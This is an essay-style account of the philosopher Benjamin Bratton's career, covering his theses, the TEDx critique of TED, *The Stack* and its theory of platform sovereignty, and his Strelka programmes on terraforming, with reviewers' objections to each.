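# Benjamin Bratton: career, books and the Antikythera program

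## Education, early teaching and UC San Diego

Benjamin Bratton (born 1968) is an American philosopher of technology. He is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and directs Antikythera, a think tank at the Berggruen Institute. His background is unusual in debates on AI, since he came to the subject through sociology, architecture schools and a web company. He disputes a common assumption in those debates, that an AI system should mirror human beings. Since 2024 he has also held a visiting post in a research group at Google, so he makes this argument with ties to the industry.

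Two terms recur throughout Bratton's career. Planetary computation, which he earlier called planetary-scale computation, is his name for the world's sensors, cables, data centres, satellites and software, taken as one infrastructure. Speculative design is the use of design to explore possible futures and test ideas, not only to make products. For example, a speculative designer might draw up a passport for a country that exists only as a computer network, to explore who would issue such a document and who would honour it.

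### Two theses and an article on Mumbai

Bratton earned a BA at UC Davis, then an MA in 1998 and a PhD in sociology in 2010 at UC Santa Barbara, where he did his doctorate under Roger Friedland.

Bratton's master's thesis was titled "Software and habitus 1.0". Habitus, a term made famous by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, means the habits, tastes and reflexes that people absorb from their social surroundings and act on without much thought. Pairing it with software raises the question of whether programs might also steer what people do before they have decided anything. The title of his doctoral thesis, "Software After States: Google, Jihad and Geoscapes", again concerns software, but at the scale of states. It also names a company and a religious movement, each with its own picture of the whole world.

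Bratton's *On Geoscapes and the Google Caliphate*, published in *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2009, the year before his doctorate, gives a short version of the argument. It starts with the November 2008 attack on Mumbai, in which the attackers used satellite mapping and telecommunications tools, including Google Earth. Many people associate such tools with a secular and cosmopolitan outlook, in which there is one planet, one picture of it, and a shared political space where differences can be settled. The attackers had a theological picture of the world instead, and the tools still worked for them.

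Bratton concludes that a single image of the Earth does not bring about a single political order. He writes that Google and jihad are in practice "interoperable" because they are so different. In engineering, the word describes systems that can work together although they share little internally. He denies that the two are equivalent, or even that one can be translated into the other. Rival maps and claims can make use of one another, and that friction produces what he calls the geoscape, the "territory of territories". Design is central to this account because someone has to make the maps.

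The main strength of this argument is that it takes maps seriously as instruments. A person who can call up a detailed image of a foreign city has a power that used to belong mostly to governments, whether or not the company that supplies the image approves. But attackers have always used other people's roads, telephones and atlases, and nobody thought this changed the nature of territory. The Mumbai attacks are good evidence that anyone can use a mapping tool, whatever they believe, but much weaker evidence that software has changed what a state is. Bratton needed a theory of the infrastructure as a whole to support that larger claim, and he later offered one in *The Stack*.

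### Yahoo!, SCI-Arc and UCLA

Bratton spent much of the time between the two degrees working outside sociology. He was director of information architecture at Razorfish, a web consultancy, in Los Angeles and New York, and director of the Advanced Strategies Group at Yahoo!, according to UC San Diego's *Benjamin Bratton*. (Information architects decide how to arrange a website's contents and how visitors find their way around them.) The European Graduate School's *Benjamin Bartton*, which misspells his name, places the doctorate and Yahoo! before his university teaching, but by 2010, the date of his dissertation, he had been teaching for nine years. He therefore wrote his doctorate on Google and the state after working in the industry and while teaching designers.

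Bratton taught at the Southern California Institute of Architecture (SCI-Arc), an independent school in Los Angeles, from 2001 to 2009, and in the Department of Design Media Arts at UCLA from 2003 to 2008. At SCI-Arc, he and the architect Hernan Diaz Alonso founded a set of courses called XLAB, in which students did hands-on laboratory work in robotics, scripting, biogenetics, genetic codification and cellular systems. The syllabus was unusual for architecture students because it treated living tissue and computer code as materials that architects might one day design with.

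Bratton's writing from these years has the same mixture. The European Graduate School lists two essays from 2004, one on "recombinant architecture" and the other on fashion and biotechnology. It also lists his introduction to a 2006 edition of *Speed and Politics* by Paul Virilio, the French theorist who treated speed and logistics as sources of political power. A 2008 article discusses the word "program", which architects use for the activities a building has to house and programmers use for code. Its subtitle describes a convergence of architecture and interface design, which is perhaps the plainest statement of why Bratton worked in an architecture school, since screens, like walls, can control who may go where.

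### The Center for Design and Geopolitics

Bratton joined UC San Diego's Department of Visual Arts in 2009. He was also based on campus at the California Institute for Telecommunications and Information Technology (Calit2), where engineers and scientists worked alongside artists. An early biography in Bracket's *Benjamin Bratton* lists him as director of a Design Policy Program there. By autumn 2010 he was appearing in public as director of the Center for Design and Geopolitics (D:GP).

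One of those appearances put Bratton in a lecture series with people who worried about advanced AI, well before he became known for disagreeing with many of them. He was scheduled to speak with the media theorist McKenzie Wark on 4 November 2010, in Parsons' *Design and Existential Risk Fall Lecture Series*. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. In *Parson's New School of Design*, Vinnitskaya (2010) listed the series' topics, which ranged from resource wars and emerging diseases to artificial intelligence and "post-singularity systems collapse". The speaker two weeks before Bratton was Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (boiteaoutils, 2010).

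The Center called itself a think tank that used speculative art and design to study how planetary-scale computation changes political geography and models of sovereignty. Progressive Geographies' *Designing Geopolitics conference* (2012) reproduced that statement along with the Center's questions for the year. The Center asked what the territory of the "Cloud Polis" is, a political community whose members share servers rather than land, and what it means to "see like a State" when networked cameras are everywhere. The second phrase recalls the political scientist James C. Scott, who described how governments simplify a society in order to count and tax it. Bratton, in the biography on his own website, credits *The Stack* with introducing the term "planetary computation", but the Center was already using "planetary-scale computation" three years before the book.

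The Center's main public events were two conferences, both called Designing Geopolitics. The first, in 2011, had speakers from 19 disciplines. Molly Steenson, a historian of architecture and computing, probably spoke there about Nicholas Negroponte's Architecture Machine Group, an early attempt at MIT to build computers that could take part in design. Girlwonder's *Designing Geopolitics* announced her talk without giving a year, but listed it in a session with the media scholars Lev Manovich and Kelly Gates that matches none of the 2012 panels.

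The second conference took place on Saturday, 2 June 2012, with policies in the morning and projects in the afternoon. HuffPost's *Designing Geopolitics* shows the range of topics. Larry Smarr, a computer scientist, described tracking measurements of his own body and speculated about how health care might change if everyone did the same. Peter Cowhey spoke about globalised economies and alternative banking. Usman Haque showed Pachube, a network for sharing live sensor data, and John Wilbanks discussed how scientists might hold data in common. Later, the Dutch design studio Metahaven presented speculative identities for online platforms, including WikiLeaks, that might one day claim sovereignty, and Alexandra Daisy Ginsberg presented work on synthetic biology.

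Bratton told HuffPost that the aim was to reconsider the geopolitical order inherited from the Treaty of Westphalia and treat the world map as "an open design question once again". Westphalian sovereignty is the principle that each state holds supreme authority within its territory. The argument for Bratton's approach is that people invented this principle and drew the borders for reasons that made sense in the age of land armies and paper records, but those borders are a poor fit for a network whose data sits in five countries at once. A mock-up of another arrangement can reveal difficulties that a policy paper leaves out.

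Carla Leitão, the architect who wrote the HuffPost report, was sympathetic but raised the awkward question of what power design has within politics. States enforce their borders with courts, police and soldiers, and even a brilliant visual identity for a stateless platform does nothing about any of those. The afternoon speakers mostly showed representations, in the form of images, brands and prototypes. These can change how people think about sovereignty, but the conference programme offered little on how that might change who holds it.

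Apart from its talks and their video recordings, the Center's output is hard to separate from Bratton's own writing. The Center has probably stopped work. MIT's *Benjamin Bratton*, a biography from around 2016 to 2018, lists him as the Center's director, but his current account of his career leaves it out. The department's page still mentions the Center, but the same text calls him an associate professor, a rank he has not held for years.

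### The TEDx talk

Until the end of 2013, the audience for Bratton's work was mostly academics and designers. That December he attacked TED in a talk at TEDxSanDiego. TED is a conference series, named for technology, entertainment and design, that puts talks of 18 minutes or less online for free. Local organisers run TEDx events and choose the speakers. *The Guardian* published the text of Bratton's talk, and the video went viral.

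The talk's best-known phrase is "middlebrow megachurch infotainment". Bratton said the typical TED talk joins an epiphany to a personal testimony, in which the speaker had a problem, went on a journey and came to a realization. The Georgia Straight's *Professor Benjamin Bratton skewers TED as harmful infotainment* quotes his word for the combination, "epiphimony". The audience comes away with a moment of wonder and a feeling that things will work out. Bratton argued that this feeling is a harmful placebo because it uses up interest and outrage that might otherwise have gone into the problem. He added that the taste for inspiration spreads, and told of an astrophysicist friend who presented his research to a possible donor. The donor turned him down for not being inspiring enough and advised him to be more like Malcolm Gladwell, the author of popular books on social science.

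Bratton also reminded the audience that San Diego's economy runs on "phones, drones and genomes", and that the same technologies are the basis of government spying, flying robots that kill people and private ownership of biological life. It is hard to address both in a format built around good news. In an interview for KPBS's *UC San Diego Professor Slams TED Talks*, he and the presenter discussed an earlier speaker on the same San Diego stage, Jason Russell, whose "Kony 2012" video campaign against the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony had drawn enormous attention and ended badly. Bratton saw it as a case of means and ends changing places, in which the campaign's content became its purpose.

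Chris Anderson, TED's curator, replied in *The Guardian* that a TED talk is not a book or a peer-reviewed paper and is not meant to replace either. He wrote that talks are meant to amplify such work and bring news of its significance to more people, who can learn enough to want to know more. Bratton told KPBS that he had nothing against popularising science, and that Anderson had defended popularisation in general as though TED were the only way to do it. He said that you do not get water by digging six one-foot wells, and that people can follow harder material than TED gives them.

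Other critics disputed Bratton's claim about research. He had said that astrophysics run like *American Idol* would be a recipe for disaster. The physicist Chad Orzel pointed out in *Overwrought Arguments About TED Are an Existential Threat to Our Civilization* that astrophysics is not run that way. In *Benjamin Bratton Explains What's Wrong with TED Talks* (2014), Open Culture asked whether anyone at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, funds projects according to how well they would fill 15 minutes, and thought Bratton was giving TED far too much credit.

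The critics have the stronger argument here, since one rich donor's remark is weak evidence about how science is funded. The placebo argument is harder to dismiss. If a talk leaves people satisfied when they ought to be uneasy, a bigger audience makes matters worse, and Anderson's reply largely misses this. The answer depends on whether viewers go on to read the book or feel they no longer need to. This could be studied, but neither Bratton nor Anderson offered any evidence about it.

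Bratton's protest resembled a TED talk itself: it was short and quotable, relied on a personal anecdote and did very well online. His prose, by contrast, could be hard to follow. A HuffPost columnist who agreed with the talk remembered interviewing him in Los Angeles years earlier about an interactive "living house" and finding his language "too oblique and heady". When KPBS asked what the public ought to be discussing instead, he named planetary-scale computation and the fracturing of modern political geography. Those were the Center's subjects, and they remain difficult to explain to a general audience.

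### The Speculative Design major and a change of title

Bratton founded the undergraduate major in Speculative Design, which the Department of Visual Arts opened in January 2016. UC San Diego (2016) reported that the first courses already had waiting lists. Bratton taught the introductory course, which covered the social, ethical and aesthetic issues in designing new technologies. Teddy Cruz taught a course on public space, and the department planned a spring course on the San Diego-Tijuana border region. Students took foundation courses, then chose among four areas (public culture and urban ecology, design computing, design systems, and media design) before taking a final studio that combined theory with a project. Fiona Raby, whose studio Dunne & Raby had done much to establish speculative design, was scheduled to give the keynote at the launch.

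"Instead of optimizing what we know, it explores what we don't know," Bratton said of the field. This reasoning is sound enough, since ordinary design education teaches people to solve problems that clients have already stated, and with a new technology, often nobody has stated the problem yet. But customers and inspectors never test imaginary products, so it is hard to tell when one has failed, and the designer's assumptions about who will live in the future can go unnoticed.

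The major has since changed in a way that is relevant to that worry. In 2016 Bratton recommended it as a foundation for "the 21st-century economy" and for an entrepreneurial path. The current description, UC San Diego's *Speculative Design (VA30)*, puts the questions "what if?" and "for whom?" ahead of market and industry demands, and includes a commitment to consider people design usually marginalizes. Students still learn 3D modelling and prototyping, and they can study machine learning as an artistic medium. The page does not describe any courses taught by Bratton.

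His own title also changed. Early biographies describe him as a "sociological, media, and design theorist". By about 2014, transmediale's *Benjamin H. Bratton* described him as a theorist whose work spans philosophy, art and design, and a few years later MIT added computer science. He is now Professor of Philosophy of Technology and Speculative Design. Sociology no longer appears in the description, but technology was already the subject of his doctorate, which he describes as one in the sociology of technology.

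The simplest explanation for the new title is that it fits what he teaches. Half of it names the major he founded, and the other half covers his courses on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, theories of how technology evolves and the intellectual history of the future. The art department in San Diego was a reasonable home for these courses because it already had close ties with engineers and gave its staff room to make things as well as write about them. A philosopher by training might still object that claims about how networks affect states are factual and should be checked by sociologists and political scientists, whatever the professor's title. The objection applies most strongly to *The Stack*, the long book that came out while the major was being prepared and did more than any academic post or programme to establish Bratton's reputation as a philosopher.

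## The Stack and its argument about sovereignty

*The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty*, which MIT Press published in early 2016, is Bratton's theory of how computers have changed political power. He had tried out the argument in a 2014 essay, *The Black Stack*, which treats planetary computation and the people and devices that use it as a single layered structure.

Engineers use the word "stack" for a set of technical layers, each of which does one job and passes information to its neighbours under fixed rules, or protocols. The best-known example is TCP/IP, the set of protocols behind the internet. Because its layers are separate, a telephone company can replace copper wire with optical fibre without anybody rewriting their email program. Bratton applies this idea to the whole planet. His Stack has six layers, from the bottom up: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User.

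Bratton now sums up the book in three claims. Computation is a global infrastructure, not only a tool. It distorts the Westphalian order of states and creates new kinds of territory. Its parts form an accidental megastructure, a vast structure that nobody planned as a whole, and each of its layers does a distinct job.

### Computation as infrastructure

Bratton argues that computation as a whole is more like a water supply than a tool, because other activities depend on it, and that it now produces much of the information people act on. Climate science is a good example. In *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, Bratton describes it as partly an achievement of supercomputing. Nobody can observe the climate of 2100, so governments negotiating over carbon emissions rely on simulations. Carswell (2019), in *Monoliths and Dimensions*, discusses another example from the book,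 Planetary Skin, a project that NASA and the network company Cisco launched in 2009 to monitor carbon worldwide. For Bratton, it showed how measuring the planet could turn into governing it.

A bolder version of the claim reverses the usual Marxist view that computing is a product of the capitalist economy. Bratton suggests that it may be equally valid to see that economy as a product of computing, and that much of what people call neoliberalism depends on arrangements that only computers made workable. In a 2016 review for Public Seminar, McKenzie Wark liked the book's close attention to how the world is made, but wanted Bratton to go further on ownership. Wark sees Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Google as all serving what Wark calls a "vectoralist class", a ruling class whose power rests on controlling information.

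Bratton explains how these companies make money, arguing that a platform exists as long as the information it gets from users is worth more than the service it gives them. He also discusses labor, including Congolese mining, the Foxconn factories that make Apple's phones and what he calls Amazon's "logistics plantations". In *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*, Scannell still finds too little about the people the system harms, and traces modern logistics back to the slave trade. The objection about ownership is harder to answer, because none of the six layers is about who owns what, and one company can own pieces of several. The model is good at showing where a phone's metals and data come from, but not who collects the profit or who could take it away from them.

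### Territory and the third institution

The Westphalian order divides the world horizontally, like a flat map. Bratton takes the word *nomos* from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who used it for the basic division of land and sea underlying a legal order. Schmitt joined the Nazi party, and Bratton says he both draws on Schmitt's work and argues against it. Bratton proposes a "nomos of the Cloud", in which authority is also divided vertically. Two neighbours can live under the same state's law but different platforms' rules, a division that does not appear on any map.

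The book's main case is the conflict between China and Google, which it calls the First Sino-Google War of 2009. Chinese hackers broke into Google, and Google pulled out of China. Bratton reads this as a clash between two ideas of territory. The Chinese government treated the internet as an extension of the state, while Google treated it as a worldwide civil society that happened to run on private servers. He also mentions Google's patents for data centres on towers in international waters, powered by the tides and cooled by the sea. It is hard to say whose courts would have jurisdiction there.

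The companies involved are platforms, which Bratton considers a third kind of institution beside states and markets. A platform centralises like a state, by setting rules that everyone must follow, and decentralises like a market, where nobody plans who will trade with whom. An online marketplace, for instance, has rigid rules about how to open an account, list a product and get paid, but nobody at the company decides who buys from whom. The platform grows through these unplanned dealings, and the company can change the rules at short notice.

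Platforms have also taken over some of the work of states, such as making maps and verifying people's identities. Bratton calls a platform in this role a Cloud Polis. Its users give it their attention and data, and in return they get an online identity and the use of a global infrastructure. Joining is voluntary, so he describes this exchange as "more extractive than constitutional".

In *Machine Vision*, an interview from before *The Stack* came out, Pepi and Jordan asked Bratton how far a Cloud Polis is just a corporation. Cristofari (2021) gives one argument for distinguishing the two in *Bratton and the Double Movement of State Platformization and Platform Institutionalization*. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because it can be cheaper to organise work inside a firm than to buy every task on the market. A platform that works through independent contractors blurs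 the line between firm and market. Platforms may be a new mixture, but private bodies have long held public powers. Stock exchanges also set rules for other people's trades, and the East India Company raised armies and collected taxes.

A more serious objection is that Bratton underrates states. He reverses the old metaphor of the state as a machine and speaks of the machine as the state. Scannell grants that some machines exert sovereign power and that plenty of officials work for machines, but doubts that any machine is a state. The quarrel between Google and China supports this objection, since Google had to leave. Cristofari offers a more defensible reading, in which the state survives but changes. Platforms come to resemble public institutions, while states copy platforms to compete with them. An example is IO, an app for public services that the Italian government created during the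 Covid-19 pandemic.

### The six layers and a ride across town

Sturlaugson's review, also titled *The Stack*, briefly defines the layers. Earth is the material base, meaning minerals, energy and the places they come from. Carswell's example is coltan, an ore used in phone components and mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where civil war and rival militias have killed millions. Cloud is the server farms, cables and databases, and the services that run on them, such as Google's. City is the built environment where people encounter the network. Bratton's model for it is the airport, which sorts people in transit with cameras, checkpoints and shops.

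Address is the system of names and numbers, such as postcodes and IP addresses, that lets a computer find a particular thing. Interface is the set of images and words through which somebody acts on the system. Touching an icon on a phone, for example, makes something happen to whatever the icon depicts. User is the position where a request starts and where the answer returns. Bratton uses the term "column" for the path down through the layers and back up.

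The table follows one such column as a passenger orders a car by phone. The example is not from the book.

| Layer | What it contributes to the ride | Who can claim authority |
|---|---|---|
| User | The passenger, the driver and the program that matches them | The company can close either person's account. A national court can rule that the driver is an employee. |
| Interface | The map, the price and the button | The company designs the screen, the phone's maker can refuse to carry the app, and a state can ban it. |
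| Address | The account, the pickup coordinates and the number plate | The company issues the account and the state issues the plate. |
| City | Streets, kerbs and taxi ranks | The city can license cars or close a street, within national law. |
| Cloud | The data centres that set the fare and store the trip | The company runs the service. The passenger's state and the state where the servers stand may both claim the records. |
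| Earth | The metals in the phone and battery, and the electricity | The states that license the mines and power stations, which may be far from the ride. |

Nobody is in charge of every row in the table. A map of national borders would not show this, which is the best reason to think in layers. Wark drew a similar lesson from the book, that each layer can have its own form of government. But the table doesn't show who can overrule whom. The company can double the fare in a second, faster than any city council can act. Yet the council or a court may be able to shut the company down, and the company has no such power over them. Sovereignty has usually meant having final authority in such disputes, and by that measure the territorial authorities in this example have kept most of theirs.

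Bogost (2017), in *Ian Bogost reviews The Stack*, also wondered whether the layers exist in nature or only in the analysis, and whether the internal combustion engine or agriculture might have the same form. Farming has its own land, depots, markets, labels and customers, which could also be described as layers. If every large technology is a stack, the model explains little about computers in particular.

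There is a partial answer to this. In TCP/IP the boundaries between layers are real, because engineers wrote the protocols that define them. The same is roughly true of Address and much of Interface, but no protocol separates the City from the Earth, so "layer" is closer to a metaphor there. Bratton partly concedes this. In 2014 he wrote that the Stack "both does and does not exist as such", and he now calls the theory a heuristic framework more than a map. A heuristic cannot take sovereignty away from anyone, so this position weakens the larger claim even though it makes the layers easier to defend.

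### Users who are not people

For Bratton, a User is anything that can send purposeful signals through the layers and get signals back, such as a person, a financial algorithm, a robot or a tree with a sensor attached. He defines it this broadly because the system responds to a signal regardless of what sent it. Someone in a driverless car is a User inside another User, since the car exchanges navigation signals of its own.

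Several beings can also make up one User. *The Black Stack* describes uProxy, a browser tool supported by Google that let a person facing internet censorship send information through the connection of somebody abroad. On the network, a person in China appeared to be both inside the country and outside it. Similarly, people who track their own bodies feel like distinct individuals when they see the first charts, but as they add data on gut bacteria, air quality and local epidemics, more and more of the data concerns things other than themselves. Bratton concludes that a bill of rights for Users would be hard to write, because it is unclear where one User stops and the next begins.

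Bratton ends the essay by arguing that people should stop demanding that an artificial intelligence care deeply about humanity, and that being irrelevant to it would be worse than being its enemy. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who said that an AI might neither hate nor love people and still have other uses for their atoms. Yudkowsky offered this indifference as a warning. Bratton agreed with him about it, but also wanted readers to give up a flattering picture of themselves.

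The functional definition works well for describing network traffic, much of which no human sends, but less well as political theory. Bratton wants to replace the familiar political subjects, such as the self-interested consumer and the citizen of a parliamentary state, with one based on what Users do. Scannell agrees that the old models should be replaced but finds the new one unclear. A sensor cannot vote or go to prison. If a person, a bot and a car jointly cause an accident, calling them a composite User does not settle who should pay for it.

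### A design brief

Bratton calls *The Stack* a design brief, a statement of what a design has to achieve. He opens with a 2013 speech in which Hillary Clinton, the outgoing US secretary of state, said that the world needed a new architecture, "more Frank Gehry than formal Greek". Clinton meant that international order could no longer rest on a few strong columns and needed a mixture of materials and structures. Bratton treats the remark as a half-formed question about what such an architecture would be.

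Bratton bases his case for redesign on the Stack's layers. Just as engineers can replace copper with fibre while the internet keeps running, people can in principle replace what fills any layer of the Stack while the rest keeps working. The "Black Stack" of the 2014 essay is his name for whatever the present Stack becomes. Bratton told Pepi and Jordan that the existing Stack was never historically or technologically inevitable. The book discusses some alternatives that did not prevail, among them Cybersyn, Stafford Beer's attempt to run the Chilean economy by computer, and Soviet plans for a national network. He also imagines a "Google Gosplan", named after the Soviet planning agency, in which a platform allocates resources better than officials or markets have. Redesign is urgent because the Stack uses so much energy. Bratton asks whether people can build the Stack fast enough to save themselves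 from the harm caused by building it.

Reviewers were unsure who was supposed to carry out this brief. Sturlaugson asked whether the book was for designers interested in geopolitics or geographers looking for design ideas, and found too little evidence in it for a usable brief. Sturlaugson also pointed out that Bratton expects redesign to produce accidents but has no theory of what happens when they collide. Scannell suspected that the label let Bratton avoid saying who would win and who would lose. In the title of the review, Scannell accuses Bratton of "managerial triumphalism", meaning that he trusts engineers and institutions to solve the problems. Scannell also argues that democracy is missing from Clinton's choice between Gehry and the Greeks, and that Bratton does not restore it.

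Bratton's best defence is a pair of stories he told Pepi and Jordan about his students. One had confused NASA with the NSA, the American electronic spying agency, and was furious that the secret police were watching the Earth from satellites. Another, in the same class, wrote a paper on poor neighbourhoods that lacked reliable environmental data and needed more monitoring. Bratton argued that people who treat all observation as oppression will miss some real harms, and that encrypting one person's messages at a time cannot fix an unequal system. He is right that a government has to be able to see pollution in order to stop it. But the neighbourhoods in the second student's paper also need some say over who collects the data and what happens to it, and his argument does little to address this. Geert Lovink's *Principles of Stacktivism* calls instead for "protocols, not platforms", which would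 keep the common rules and do without the company in the middle.

Carswell avoids the problem by reading the book as theory-fiction, a kind of writing that mixes philosophical argument with invented worlds. Bratton himself says it may be partly science fiction. He had already published a purer example in *Dispute Plan to Prevent Future Luxury Constitution* (2015), a collection of short fictions about architecture, utopias and political violence. According to the publisher's description in e-flux's *Dual book launch with Benjamin H. Bratton*, terrorists and security planners in these pieces rely on the same models, ruses and doubles. Readers often cannot tell which references are real, and titles such as "The Orchid Mantis of Sanzhi" do not help. This suits a book of stories, but *The Stack* also makes a claim about who governs, and readers need to know which parts of that claim are true.

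### The 2026 edition and hemispherical stacks

MIT Press published a tenth-anniversary edition of *The Stack* in February 2026 with a new preface. Gray Area announced a lecture by Bratton to mark the edition, *The Stack Decade (Told You So)*, for 18 March. The title suggests that he thinks the intervening years have proved him right.

In the article adapted from the preface, Bratton recalls that he wrote most of the book between 2011 and 2014, when the American government expected wider internet access to bring down autocracies. He sees two large changes since then. Artificial intelligence is replacing what fills the layers, and it has changed the User layer most, since an AI agent can be both a person's interface to the system and a User itself. The Stack has also multiplied into what he calls "hemispherical stacks", with American, Chinese, Indian and European versions, each tied to its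 region's government.

Bratton argues that as software takes over functions of the state, whoever controls the software does some of the governing, so a government that depends on foreign systems has lost part of its power. In his account, states therefore try to secure their own minerals, electricity and cloud services and shut out foreign ones. He points to app bans, companies withdrawing from markets, and closer ties between platforms and the states that host them. He sees the break-up of world politics into rival blocs and the break-up of planetary computation as the same event.

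This is a good reply to the critics who thought he had dismissed the state. The 2014 essay had already said that states might become cloud platforms and take back the functions they had lost. But the same passage said that platforms might overwhelm states, or that the two might diverge, and it ended with "all of the above, or none of the above". A forecast that broad could hardly have been wrong. Since then, platforms have increasingly operated inside the expanded borders of a state or bloc, which is closer to what China wanted in its 2009 dispute with Google than to what Google wanted.

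The article does not address the objections about ownership, labour and democracy, and the new idea makes the objection about democracy more pressing. Bratton called the original megastructure accidental because nobody had planned the whole. But a government that bans foreign apps and secures its own minerals and data centres is planning much of it, and it is fair to ask who gave the people building a stack deliberately the authority to do so.

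## Strelka, The Terraforming and The Revenge of the Real

From 2016 to 2022 Bratton was program director at the Strelka Institute for Media, Architecture and Design in Moscow, though he still lived mainly in San Diego. Reviewers of *The Stack* had asked who was supposed to carry out its design brief, and at Strelka he had students who could attempt it. In those years he also wrote two short polemics, *The Terraforming* and *The Revenge of the Real*, which argue that societies have to measure and govern themselves as part of a living planet.

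### The institute and its two programmes

Strelka began in 2009 with money from the Russian oligarch Alexander Mamut and guidance from the Dutch architect Rem Koolhaas, according to The Architect's Newspaper. It was a non-profit postgraduate school that charged no tuition. e-flux's *Strelka Institute for Media, Architecture and Design* gives the school's purpose as finding new perspectives on contemporary Russia. Strelka also had a consultancy that ran architecture competitions with Russian mayors and saw Zaryadye Park, next to the Kremlin, through to completion. Bratton later said the reasoning behind this work was that cities outlast the regimes that build them, so well-trained designers could improve people's lives even under a bad government.

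The first of Bratton's programmes, The New Normal, ran from 2017 to 2019 and studied what planetary computation was doing to cities. EastEast counts ninety researchers from thirty countries and more than forty teachers, though Bratton gives only 25 countries for both of his programmes together. Each year's group included architects, programmers, filmmakers, philosophers, novelists and economists. They alternated between seminars, studio work and technical workshops, so they soon had to turn ideas from the reading into prototypes. Bratton wanted the first group to start from the present rather than a distant future.

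CLOT Magazine's *Programme* describes two of that group's projects. One of them, Common Task, was an alternative history of Russia that connected cosmism with the quantified self. Cosmism was a Russian school of thought whose 19th-century founder, Nikolai Fedorov, believed humanity's common task was to bring back the dead and settle space. The quantified-self movement promotes the kind of self-tracking that Larry Smarr had described at Bratton's 2012 conference. Both treat the limits of the body as an engineering problem, and pairing them makes it possible to imagine self-tracking, a Californian hobby, as a Russian national project.

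The other project, PHI, used a simulation to explore whether renewable energy could give people and non-humans a reason to work together. They would deal with each other through a blockchain, a shared ledger that lets strangers make transactions without having to trust one another. This applied Bratton's broad idea of a User, which can be a machine or a tree with a sensor.

Bratton, Nicolay Boyadjiev and Nick Axel collected 22 projects in a 548-page book, also called *The New Normal*. The Plan's *The New Normal* says the projects show how speculative urban design can enter decisions earlier. Metropolis' *Strelka Institute's Three-Year Research Agenda Culminates with The New Normal* praises the book's humility about cities but suggests that the work may be less practical than Bratton claimed. A simulation like PHI may well expose a flaw in an energy market's rules, but it affects a decision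 only if a utility or a ministry uses it.

The second programme, The Terraforming, was planned for 2020 to 2022, with 30 researchers in each five-month course. According to Dezeen's *The Terraforming think-tank by the Strelka Institute*, the plan included field trips to remote parts of Russia, and the researchers were to present their proposals as texts and films. The teachers included the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads the Google group where Bratton now holds a visiting post.

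The pandemic arrived partway through the first course, and its nine teams and four research fellows presented their work online. One team proposed Kosmos Law, a legal framework and model of governance. *Quarantinology*, another project from the programme, by Maughan, Castillo Vinuesa and colleagues, described an imagined "Quar Fest" in 2030. It started from a real 2019 concert inside the video game *Fortnite*, which drew 10.7 million players, and described festivals moving online and back as governments imposed and relaxed quarantines.

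Bratton was also a visiting professor at NYU Shanghai from 2019 to 2022. He edited *Machine Decision Is Not Final* with Anna Greenspan and Bogna Konior, two scholars from that university. The book collects historical, theoretical and fictional essays on cybernetics and AI in China, and considers how that history relates to Western accounts. This is a useful correction, since anyone who takes the American history of AI as the normal one will see the Chinese history only as a late copy or a deviation. In Palladium's *Benjamin H. Bratton on Terraforming the World Order* (2021), Bratton made a similar point about economics. He said that Western distinctions between capitalism and socialism do not fit China since 1978, and called China's coordination of its economy a success. He did not discuss the harm that the Communist Party's control had done to the people living under it.

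### Why terraform the Earth?

Science-fiction writers used the word "terraforming" for making Mars or the Moon habitable. In *The Terraforming*, Bratton (2019) applies it both to what people have already done to Earth over the past few centuries, mostly by building cities and without anyone planning the result, and to what they must now do deliberately if the planet is to keep supporting complex life. Bratton told Palladium that the changes already under way would transform the Earth even if everyone gave up industry tomorrow. He therefore thinks people can choose only what kind of planet to make.

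Bratton calls the concept of climate change an "epistemological accomplishment" of planetary computation, because climate change is a statistical pattern over generations that nobody could have seen without that computation.

But knowing has not led to enough action. Bratton compares climate models with financial ones. A trading model that predicts a fall in prices can trigger a sale within seconds, while a climate model produces a report that governments may ignore. Bratton wants mechanisms that connect climate models to action, such as a carbon tax backed by a large system for measuring emissions. This is why he defends "surveillance" of carbon flows.

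Some of his other proposals reuse institutions that environmentalists dislike. Holly Jean Buck, who taught on the programme, pointed out that burying hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon would take something like the oil industry's pipelines and wells, run in reverse. Bratton also wants to redirect armies, which are publicly owned and good at logistics. He exaggerated when he called the military the largest item in every budget (the US government spends more on Social Security), but few other public bodies can move so many people and machines at short notice.

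Bratton expects changes in technology to come before the necessary changes in politics. He contrasts this with the approach of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, which in his account hopes to change people's minds first, then culture, politics and the economy, and only then technology. He thinks that sequence takes too long. The need for speed is the best argument for his position, since reports from the UN's climate panel indicate that even modest temperature targets require removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

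The argument from computer models is weaker. A model can estimate the effect of closing coal plants or eating less meat as readily as that of burying carbon, so the fact that people learned of the problem through computers does not favour a technical solution. In *Planetary Change, On Benjamin Bratton's Terraforming and the Strelka 2020 programme*, Cho found the book compelling but thought it underrated politics and economics. Cho's example is nuclear power, which Bratton wants environmentalists to consider. Engineers can build the reactors, but people still have to agree on how many to build, who regulates them and who lives near the waste.

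### Who decides?

Godofredo Pereira, who teaches environmental architecture in London, pressed this objection hardest in *A response by Godofredo Pereira to Benjamin Bratton’s 18 Lessons*. In "18 Lessons of Quarantine Urbanism", an essay from early in the pandemic, Bratton had called for statistical models to become a key medium of government and remain one after the virus. Pereira argues that more sensors alone never make a better model, because somebody has to choose what to measure and what to leave out. For instance, a planner who counts only carbon may prefer a fast-growing plantation to a forest where people live.

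Pereira also asked who Bratton's "we" was, when the virus was disproportionately killing Black people in Britain and the United States. Bratton had suggested in the essay that international troops might protect the Amazon in the next fire season. Pereira answered that armies had spent five centuries helping to extract resources from such places, and asked why Bratton would send soldiers against loggers but not the people who profit from logging.

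Bratton came closest to replying in an interview with Palladium a few months later. Borrowing from the political theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, he distinguished a democracy of means, in which everyone takes part in every decision, from a "democracy of ends", in which a society can understand itself well enough to steer towards a goal it has chosen. He gave the example of a water tap, which people can use without first calling a committee meeting, and he regards this as an achievement of politics. He also argued that if every basic service were always open to negotiation, a small group could capture it.

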